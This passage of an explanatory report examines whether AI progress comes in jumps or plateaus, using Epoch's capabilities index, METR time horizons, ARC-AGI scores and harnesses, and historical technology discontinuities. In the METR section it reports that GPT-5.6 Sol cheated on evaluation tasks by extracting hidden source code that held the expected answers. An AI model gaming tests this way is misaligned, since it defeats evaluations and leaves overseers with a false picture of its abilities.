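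Minsky's mesas pose the same difficulty. A model that never solves a problem is on flat ground, and reinforcement learning can't improve it until it has some chance of success, which pretraining provides. This may be why reasoning training took off only after years of scaling, even though reinforcement learning is decades old and researchers had been prompting models to write out their working since 2022.

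DeepSeek applied the method to an existing base model without enlarging it or repeating its pretraining. The model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. OpenAI reported a similar difference between its earlier model GPT-4o and o1.

| Model and method on AIME 2024 | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
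| o1, most common answer of 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts by a learned score | 93% |

The table also shows the effect of using more computation at answer time. Sixty-four attempts took about 64 times as much computation as one and added 9 points. Even a single attempt by o1 takes a lot of computation, because the model may write thousands of tokens of working first. In OpenAI's own chart, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation per answer, much as search depth in chess rises with the logarithm of speed. Hoel was right about the cost and the narrowness. Reviewers did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in personal writing, and its large gains were in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

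Reasoning training is a new class of method by the criterion in the first section, because its guidance comes from checking the model's own attempts rather than from human writing, as in pretraining. One finding suggests that the difference is smaller than it looks. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their reasoning-trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. Training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally. That reliability is still very useful, because a model that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success, and a user without an answer key cannot tell which attempt is right.

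### Testing the record with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best public measure of whether language models as a whole jumped is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A few mathematics scores are not enough to show this. The ECI assumes that each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and that a model's score rises along an S-curve as its ability increases relative to the difficulty. Because different benchmarks test some of the same models, a harder new benchmark can continue the scale when an old one saturates. The unit is arbitrary, and Epoch originally set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

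| Model | Date | ECI | Points since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 4.2 in 15 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 12.3 in 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 7.7 in 8 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 17 in 13 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November 2026 | 174 | 7 in about 2 months |

Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before, an increase of about 90 per cent. A later estimate, using data up to September 2026, put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's in-house version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

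These figures fit a change in the rate of progress better than a jump. The step to o1 was the largest of 2024, but at the old rate of 8 points a year it equals a year and a half of progress, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a jump. The total gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 is 48 points, or six years of progress at the old rate.

The best score rose by only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so people in 2024 had some reason to think that progress had slowed. But GPT-4 was an unusually strong model, and the slowdown lasted little more than a year before a new class of method ended it.

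The newest score, for Claude Fable 5.2, is higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The model's 7-point lead over Astra equals about half a year of progress. Epoch also changed how it fits the index in 2026 and introduced better estimates of its uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so small differences between scores published at different times may not mean much.

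### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do most of the tasks first to establish how long each one takes. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed in half its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to complete a two-hour task.

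In January 2026, METR estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and it compared the horizon's doubling times under the old and new collections (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
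| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress sped up on both collections of tasks. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. But changing the tasks altered the recent doubling time by almost a fifth, although the models were nearly the same. Only 31 of the tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR estimated the time for 26 of those. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 170 to 729 minutes. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

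Models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. For example, METR (2026) found that the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

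On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a harder collection of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. This is about 110 days, within the range of METR's January estimates for recent models. The ECI points to a similar rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success, so 15 points a year means a doubling every four months.

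The new collection also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. This weakness is roughly what one would expect, because reasoning training needs answers that a program can check. Progress in a field can plateau on one kind of task while the field's best-known chart keeps rising.

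Ordinary work inside AI companies is also harder than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which implies that the real horizon at least doubled in seven months. It was still only a few hours, whereas METR's tests suggested a week. Naam estimates that at 80 per cent success OpenAI's agents could handle tasks of only 16 minutes, about 3 per cent of the length the benchmarks imply. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so these data do not settle the rate of improvement either.

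### One speed-up or two

An average across companies can hide which company's rate of progress changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the speed-up that year was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models improved at their old rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled and they took the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reasoning training.

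METR gives a different explanation for the later speed-up. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this, and attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It acknowledged that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, which is when nostalgebraist says the change happened.

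The same scores can also be read as a leap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that a single leap at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate fits fairly well for the models Anthropic has released. Scores from unreleased models rule out a leap with no change in rate. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a leap at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. There are too few models to tell from the curve which account is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reading against it.

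### A model that predicts a plateau

In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were consistent with the whole record being the early part of a curve that is about to flatten. They treated ability as a product of components, including pretraining and reasoning, each of which follows an S-curve. When one component flattens, the next can keep the total rising, but if no new component arrives, progress ends.

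The following invented example multiplies two S-curves of equal height, with the second four time units behind the first.

| Time | First curve | Second curve | Product | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.000006 | |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 49 times |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 31 times |
| 6 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 12 times |
| 8 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 4.7 times |
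| 10 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.879 | 1.8 times |

At first the product grows almost exponentially, because both curves do. Growth then slows as each curve passes its midpoint. The growth factors in the last column never increase, and the same is true of any product of plain S-curves, so such a product cannot explain why METR's doubling time became shorter. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem in the version they fitted to the data by multiplying base ability by one plus a reasoning term. That factor stays at one for models without reasoning training, so growth can speed up when reasoning training is introduced.

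Fitted to 15 leading models released up to November 2025, this version put the midpoint of pretraining in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. A simpler fit, with one S-curve for everything, put the midpoint in June 2025. METR had measured o3 at 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 at 109 in July, and an S-curve is at half its final height at the midpoint, so this curve implied a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

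METR had rejected S-curves because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when no slowdown is visible yet. Results since then support METR. Claude Opus 4.5 had already measured 289 minutes on the old tasks before the paper appeared, though with a very wide error range, and later models passed 16 hours. The two-part forecast has also done badly so far. Extrapolating METR's seven-month doubling time from the last model in the fit gives about 8 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was released. Astra measured about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. Even if the change of tasks explains part of the difference, the exponential that Ge and colleagues considered too optimistic was too low.

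Ge and colleagues offered their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and admitted that it had more adjustable parameters than METR's. Their claim that progress will stop without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is harder to refute. Companies have changed a great deal about training since 2025 and published little of it, so anyone could call some of those changes a breakthrough after the fact. The first section described the same problem for new classes of method.

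### Few large improvements or many small ones

Better training methods let a developer reach the same loss with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated this effect from over 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The transformer, the network design used in nearly all large language models since its invention in 2017, reduced the computation needed by a factor of between 3 and 46. That equals one to four years of progress at the average rate, so even the field's most famous invention would fall short of a ten-year jump.

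Hans Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho's estimates imply that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other published improvements added less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of under a hundredfold, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

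They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM, which reads a text in order and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can refer back to any earlier token directly. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, while many other innovations helped by about the same factor at every scale. The total gain, extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, was a factor of 6,930. Most of it came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and much of the rest came from Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and training text.

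A made-up calculation shows how one invention can do this. Suppose an old and a new method start out equally efficient, but to reach a given lower loss, the new one needs C times its starting computation and the old one needs C^1.2 times. The new method is then 4 times as efficient when C is a thousand, 16 times at a million, and 63 times at a billion, even though nobody has improved either method. New methods of factoring gained their advantage in a similar way.

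If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a large invention can look like years of small ones. The transformer was introduced in a single paper, but its benefits accumulated over the next six years as training runs grew, which would produce a smooth trend in efficiency. Their weak point is that they extrapolate from experiments far smaller than the models of 2023. Ho's estimate has a similar weakness, because it assumes that an innovation saves the same share of computation at every scale. The two accounts differ most for small models, where the experiments suggest much slower progress than the eight-month figure does.

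## The ARC-AGI tests

On a graph, scores on the ARC-AGI tests, a series of visual puzzles and games that people find fairly easy, look more like jumps and plateaus than most records in AI. Most benchmark scores rose as language models grew, but ordinary language models scored close to zero on the first ARC-AGI version for four years, until a new kind of model scored over 75 per cent. Scores started near zero again on the second and third versions, but rose faster each time.

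### The puzzles and their purpose

Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that objects fall down, so the first grid in each pair would show coloured shapes at various heights and the second would show the same shapes resting at the bottom.

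The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the tests, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule and only a few examples, and solving it takes no language or factual knowledge. The puzzles used for official scoring are secret. Training a larger model on more text should help little with these puzzles, because the text does not contain their rules.

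### The flat line from 2020 to 2024

For several years the test worked as Chollet intended. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, a rise that would have taken more than fifty years at the earlier rate of 5 points in four years.

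Other kinds of programs had done much better than language models all along. The table combines results from several puzzle sets that differ in difficulty, so small differences in score mean little.

| Date | System | How it finds an answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Predicts the grid directly | 0% |
| 2020 | Competition winner | Searches combinations of hand-written operations | 20% |
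| 2024 | GPT-4o | Predicts the grid directly | 5% |
| 2024 | Ryan Greenblatt's program | Searches programs that GPT-4o writes | 43% |
| November 2024 | MindsAI | Trains on each puzzle's own examples | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | Reasons at length before answering | 75.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Reasons at length before answering | 97.5% |

The 2020 winner strung together simple operations on grids and kept any combination that turned all the example inputs into the right outputs. This is ordinary search, with the usual combinatorial explosion. Greenblatt (not the author of the 1967 chess program) had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model debug the most promising. GPT-4o solved 5 per cent of the puzzles when asked directly and 43 per cent with this method.

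MindsAI used test-time training, which takes a trained language model and briefly trains it further on a puzzle's examples and altered copies of them, so that every puzzle gets its own version of the model. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that no model that predicted the grid directly without such training scored above 11 per cent.

The flat line therefore showed results for only one class of method. The best score by any method rose from 20 per cent in 2020 to 33 per cent by early 2024, and MindsAI gained another 22.5 points during that year's five-month competition. The o3 preview beat the best earlier result on the same puzzles by 22 points. A gain of that size would have taken about seven years at the pace of 2020 to early 2024, or five months at the pace of the competition. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and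 at its medium setting it scored 53 per cent, slightly less than the competition's winning entry.

Chollet and his colleagues took the slow progress before 2024 as a sign that progress towards general intelligence "had stalled". There was also little money for working on the test, with $20,000 in prizes in the 2020 competition compared with over $1 million in 2024. Much of the test was already within reach in 2020, when 49 per cent of the secret puzzles were solved by at least one team, always with some form of brute-force search.

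### The second and third versions

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0 per cent. Chollet and colleagues regard any score under 5 per cent as noise.

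Scores then rose quickly. In November a team from Nvidia won that year's competition with 24 per cent, using test-time training. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent at about the same time. The best score had reportedly reached 84.6 per cent by February 2026. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol then scored more than 90 per cent on each of the first two versions. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on the second.

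ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few controls, but no instructions, and has to discover both what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring system that rewards using few actions. The score for each level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human player needs by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. If the human needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the formula gives 1 per cent, but the model earns nothing because testers stop it at five times the human number.

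The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. This figure depends on the scoring method. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the same model 0.25 per cent, from an earlier version of the paper that compared models with the second-best of ten people. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent by July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

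### Two scores on the same day

On 3 September, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes its actions back, and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own memory features, which for Astra preserve hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations instead of dropping the earlier parts.

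A model that forgets what it has worked out has to work it out again or act without it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this matters. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from the same model under different conditions, so the 37-point difference is not a gain over time. But many people compared the 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 for Astra. Sol had already scored 38.3 per cent in July with OpenAI's memory features, so about a third of the gap between 7.8 and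 99.9 comes from the change of harness. This estimate is rough, because Sol's two scores may come from different sets of games. OpenAI titled its result *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8.

A more serious problem is that some harnesses contain help for particular games. With one built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. Chollet accepts general memory features that any customer can use but rejects harnesses made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but scores on the Provider Adapter leave it almost no room for improvement.

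### Steady ability and S-shaped scores

A pass-or-fail test can produce a steep rise in scores even when ability improves at a constant rate. Suppose a test has 100 puzzles at eight levels of difficulty, with 1 puzzle at the lowest level, then 4, 15, 30, 30, 15, 4 and 1. A model solves every puzzle up to its own level, which rises by one each year. In year 5 the testers build a second test in which every puzzle is five levels harder.

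| Year | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | |
| 2 | 5% | |
| 3 | 20% | |
| 4 | 50% | |
| 5 | 80% | 0% |
| 6 | 95% | 1% |
| 7 | 99% | 5% |
| 8 | 100% | 20% |
| 9 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 80% |

The 30 points gained in year 4 would have taken more than seven years at the rate of year 2, but nothing unusual happened that year. Most of the puzzles are of medium difficulty, so the model starts solving them at about the same time.

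One way to correct for this is to divide the points won by the points missed. On the first test, this ratio goes from 1/99 to 5/95, then 20/80, and so on, growing four- or fivefold every year. The next table gives the same ratio for successive leading scores on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness.

| Model | Score | Points won per point missed | Increase since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.005 | |
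| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 3.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.085 | 5.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 | 5.1 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 | 3.9 times |

Each gain in percentage points was larger than the one before. The ratio rose by a fairly similar factor each time, though by less at Astra than at the two models before it. In these figures, Astra looks more like one stage of a fast climb than the "step-function change" ARC Prize called it. But the whole climb took only about half a year, and the models did not appear at equal intervals.

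ARC-AGI-3 is not strictly pass-or-fail, but its scoring has a similar effect. A model that cuts its actions from eight times the human number to four times, then twice, then the same number, would score 0, 6, 25 and 100 per cent on a level. Epoch's broader index also suggests that ability rose steadily, since the best score on it grew at about its usual rate in the year before Astra.

### Method, money and practice

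The S-shape does not explain ARC-AGI-1 nearly as well. If ordinary language models had merely been at the bottom of the curve in 2024, later ones should have climbed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did reach 14 per cent that year, but *ARC-AGI-3* says that the latest models without extended reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. The change of method must therefore account for much of the rise. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report further evidence for this: a network that repeatedly revises its own answer scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla.

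On the later versions, the models that did badly at first and the ones that did well later were all reasoning models. Their makers may have changed something fundamental in between, but they have published too little for outsiders to tell.

Spending explains part of the early results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that using 172 times as much computation raised o3-preview's score from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent, or about 1.6 points per doubling. The cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, while a person costs about $5. The paper on ARC-AGI-2 puts o3's costs at $200 and $20,000, so these figures are uncertain. On ARC-AGI-2, a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers raised the model's score from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31.

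Later models did better for less money, so rising budgets cannot explain the whole trend. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the first two versions cost very little per puzzle. Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run on the Standard harness was also its cheapest there, at $26,098, while a run with medium reasoning cost $48,090 and scored 38.6 per cent. The better run still cost about $475 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for human testers, before bonuses.

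It is harder to tell how much companies trained for the test. A developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions, and learn from the successful attempts. The secret puzzles would then be of a familiar kind, and the model would have gained its skill through practice, which Chollet wanted to prevent. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, perhaps by accident. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours while reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles, which have been public since 2019, but not that practice produced its score, and Chollet and colleagues admit that they cannot measure the effect.

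There is better evidence for ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, and ARC Prize credited its high score to stronger reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that score with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Witness is only one small benchmark, but the results suggest that some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 does not carry over to other games.

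### Why each new version starts near zero

The designers choose tasks that people can do and current models cannot, which is the main reason first scores are low. In the invented example, the second test starts at zero even though the model has never stopped improving. Neither later version had a long plateau. Gemini 3 Pro reached 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 within a year of the test's release, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 30 per cent in about four months.

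The new versions exposed weaknesses that scores on the old version hadn't shown. The released o3 solved about half of ARC-AGI-1 and almost none of ARC-AGI-2, even though both use the same kind of grid. Its success on the first test depended partly on the rules being simple.

Only ARC-AGI-1 has a record long enough to contain a plateau, and the scores of ordinary language models did plateau on it. A new class of method ended that plateau, as the jumps-and-plateaus claim predicts. But the best score across all methods was still rising slowly during those years, and it sped up before o3 appeared. This better fits the rival account from the first section, in which each method follows its own S-curve and another takes over before progress stops.

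## Jumps and plateaus counted across many benchmarks and technologies

ARC-AGI-1 fits part of the jumps-and-plateaus claim and chess hardly fits it, so the choice of case can make the claim look true or false. A count across many cases is harder to bias this way, as long as it includes cases without a jump. Several groups have counted jumps or plateaus in old technologies, AI benchmarks and research papers, but they measured different things, so their totals can't simply be added.

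### Jumps in 38 technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. The investigation measures each jump by how many years early the new result arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so this is a 95-year jump.

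AI Impacts counted every jump of at least ten years' worth of progress and classed those of at least 100 years as large. Many of the old records are patchy, so its researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to fall clearly outside it. They found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were large and clear. Ten events account for those 14, because some events caused jumps in two or more overlapping trends.

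| Year | Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
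| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | about 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| 1987 | A copper-oxide superconductor | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, clear jump. These jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

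Transatlantic flight shows how steady improvement can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of that decade, but it could cover only hundreds of feet. Planes got faster every year without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. By the time one could, planes were much faster than ships, so the record jumped by years' worth of improvement at once. In the overlapping S-curves described in the first section, by contrast, a new method overtakes the old one gradually because no minimum range keeps it from competing earlier.

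Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in sixteen trends that tracked a single attractive feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and these had only two jumps, neither of them large. AI benchmarks are more like this second group, since developers work directly on raising the scores, though six trends are too few to prove much.

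The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential curve for ship size. But the sizes of Royal Navy ships had been following a hyperbola, a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them look larger in fields that move slowly. In about a thousand years, ordinary explosives went from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, which is two doublings. The atomic bombs of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which is another eleven doublings, or over 5,000 years of progress at the old rate. At the eight-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues estimated for the efficiency of language-model training, eleven doublings take just over seven years, so an equally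 large jump would not reach the ten-year threshold.

Neither of the two AI trends in the sample, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, had a jump of ten years. The ImageNet finding, from AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, is based on only two years of earlier results.

### What happened after the jumps

In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace concluded that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, which is close to the opposite of the claim that a stall follows a large gain. She called her conclusion a quick observation that someone should check.

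Superconductors show how both views can be right. Their record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of 1986 and 1987, and AI Impacts puts the later rate at 5.7 degrees a year. But the later rise was very uneven. The record went from about 30 degrees above absolute zero to about 125 by 1988, then did not rise again for 27 years.

That flat stretch comes from AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), which looks for plateaus in 11 series, several of which also appear in the study of jumps. It lists 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. These figures suggest that technologies often improve for a few decades and then stop for a few decades.

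Long stalls followed at least four of the ten large, clear jumps. The Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for some forty years. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, and bridge spans hardly grew for 45 years after 1937. The fourth stall followed the jump in superconductors. In three of the four cases, the record rose further before it stalled, so an observer would have reported either faster progress or a plateau, depending on how long they watched.

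The 18 plateaus are somewhat uncertain because the researchers identified them by eye. Two are slowdowns in particle accelerators, where progress never stopped. At least three were still going when the data ended, which biases the average length of 21 years downward. Several coincide with the Second World War, when engineers were working on other things, and cheap fuel may have removed the incentive to make tractors more efficient. By the first section's definition, a flat stretch is a plateau only if people keep working on the problem, which AI Impacts did not check.

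Its page offers six possible explanations, and one comes close to the claim about AI. Devendra Sahal argued in 1981 that engineers gradually perfect a basic design, that progress stops when they reach its best version, and that a new basic design starts it again. Lasers fit this well. The intensity of the brightest artificial light stayed about the same from 1943 until around 1960, when lasers arrived and raised it ten-billion-fold in 16 years. Progress then stopped again for 19 years. But the records after that second stall also came from lasers, so it arguably ended without a new basic design.

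### The shapes of benchmark curves

Technologies such as pyramids and bombs may be poor guides to AI. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined AI benchmarks directly. It used results up to 2021 on 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores. Most benchmarks had too few results to form a curve, so the researchers kept only those with at least five record scores spanning at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. A program then grouped the curves by shape.

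| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Little improvement, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Continuous growth, for which Ott and colleagues give ImageNet as their example, was about twice as common as a stall followed by a burst.

A burst in this study need not be large, because the researchers rescaled all the curves to the same height and length before comparing them. Scores of 10, 15, 20 and 90 per cent then have exactly the same shape as scores of 90.00, 90.05, 90.10 and 90.80. The rescaling also hides how long a plateau lasted, so a stall of six months can look like one of six years.

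Missing results can also make steady progress look like bursts. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that Papers With Code had only about a third of record-setting results. If a score rose by two points every few months but the website lacked the results from the middle of that period, the curve would show a plateau and then a jump.

The 378 curves that flattened can't all be counted as plateaus in the sense used here, because some may reflect lost interest or saturation. The paper mentions both possibilities but doesn't sort the curves by cause. It describes itself more as a study of how researchers use benchmarks than of what AI can do.

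### How large the improvements are

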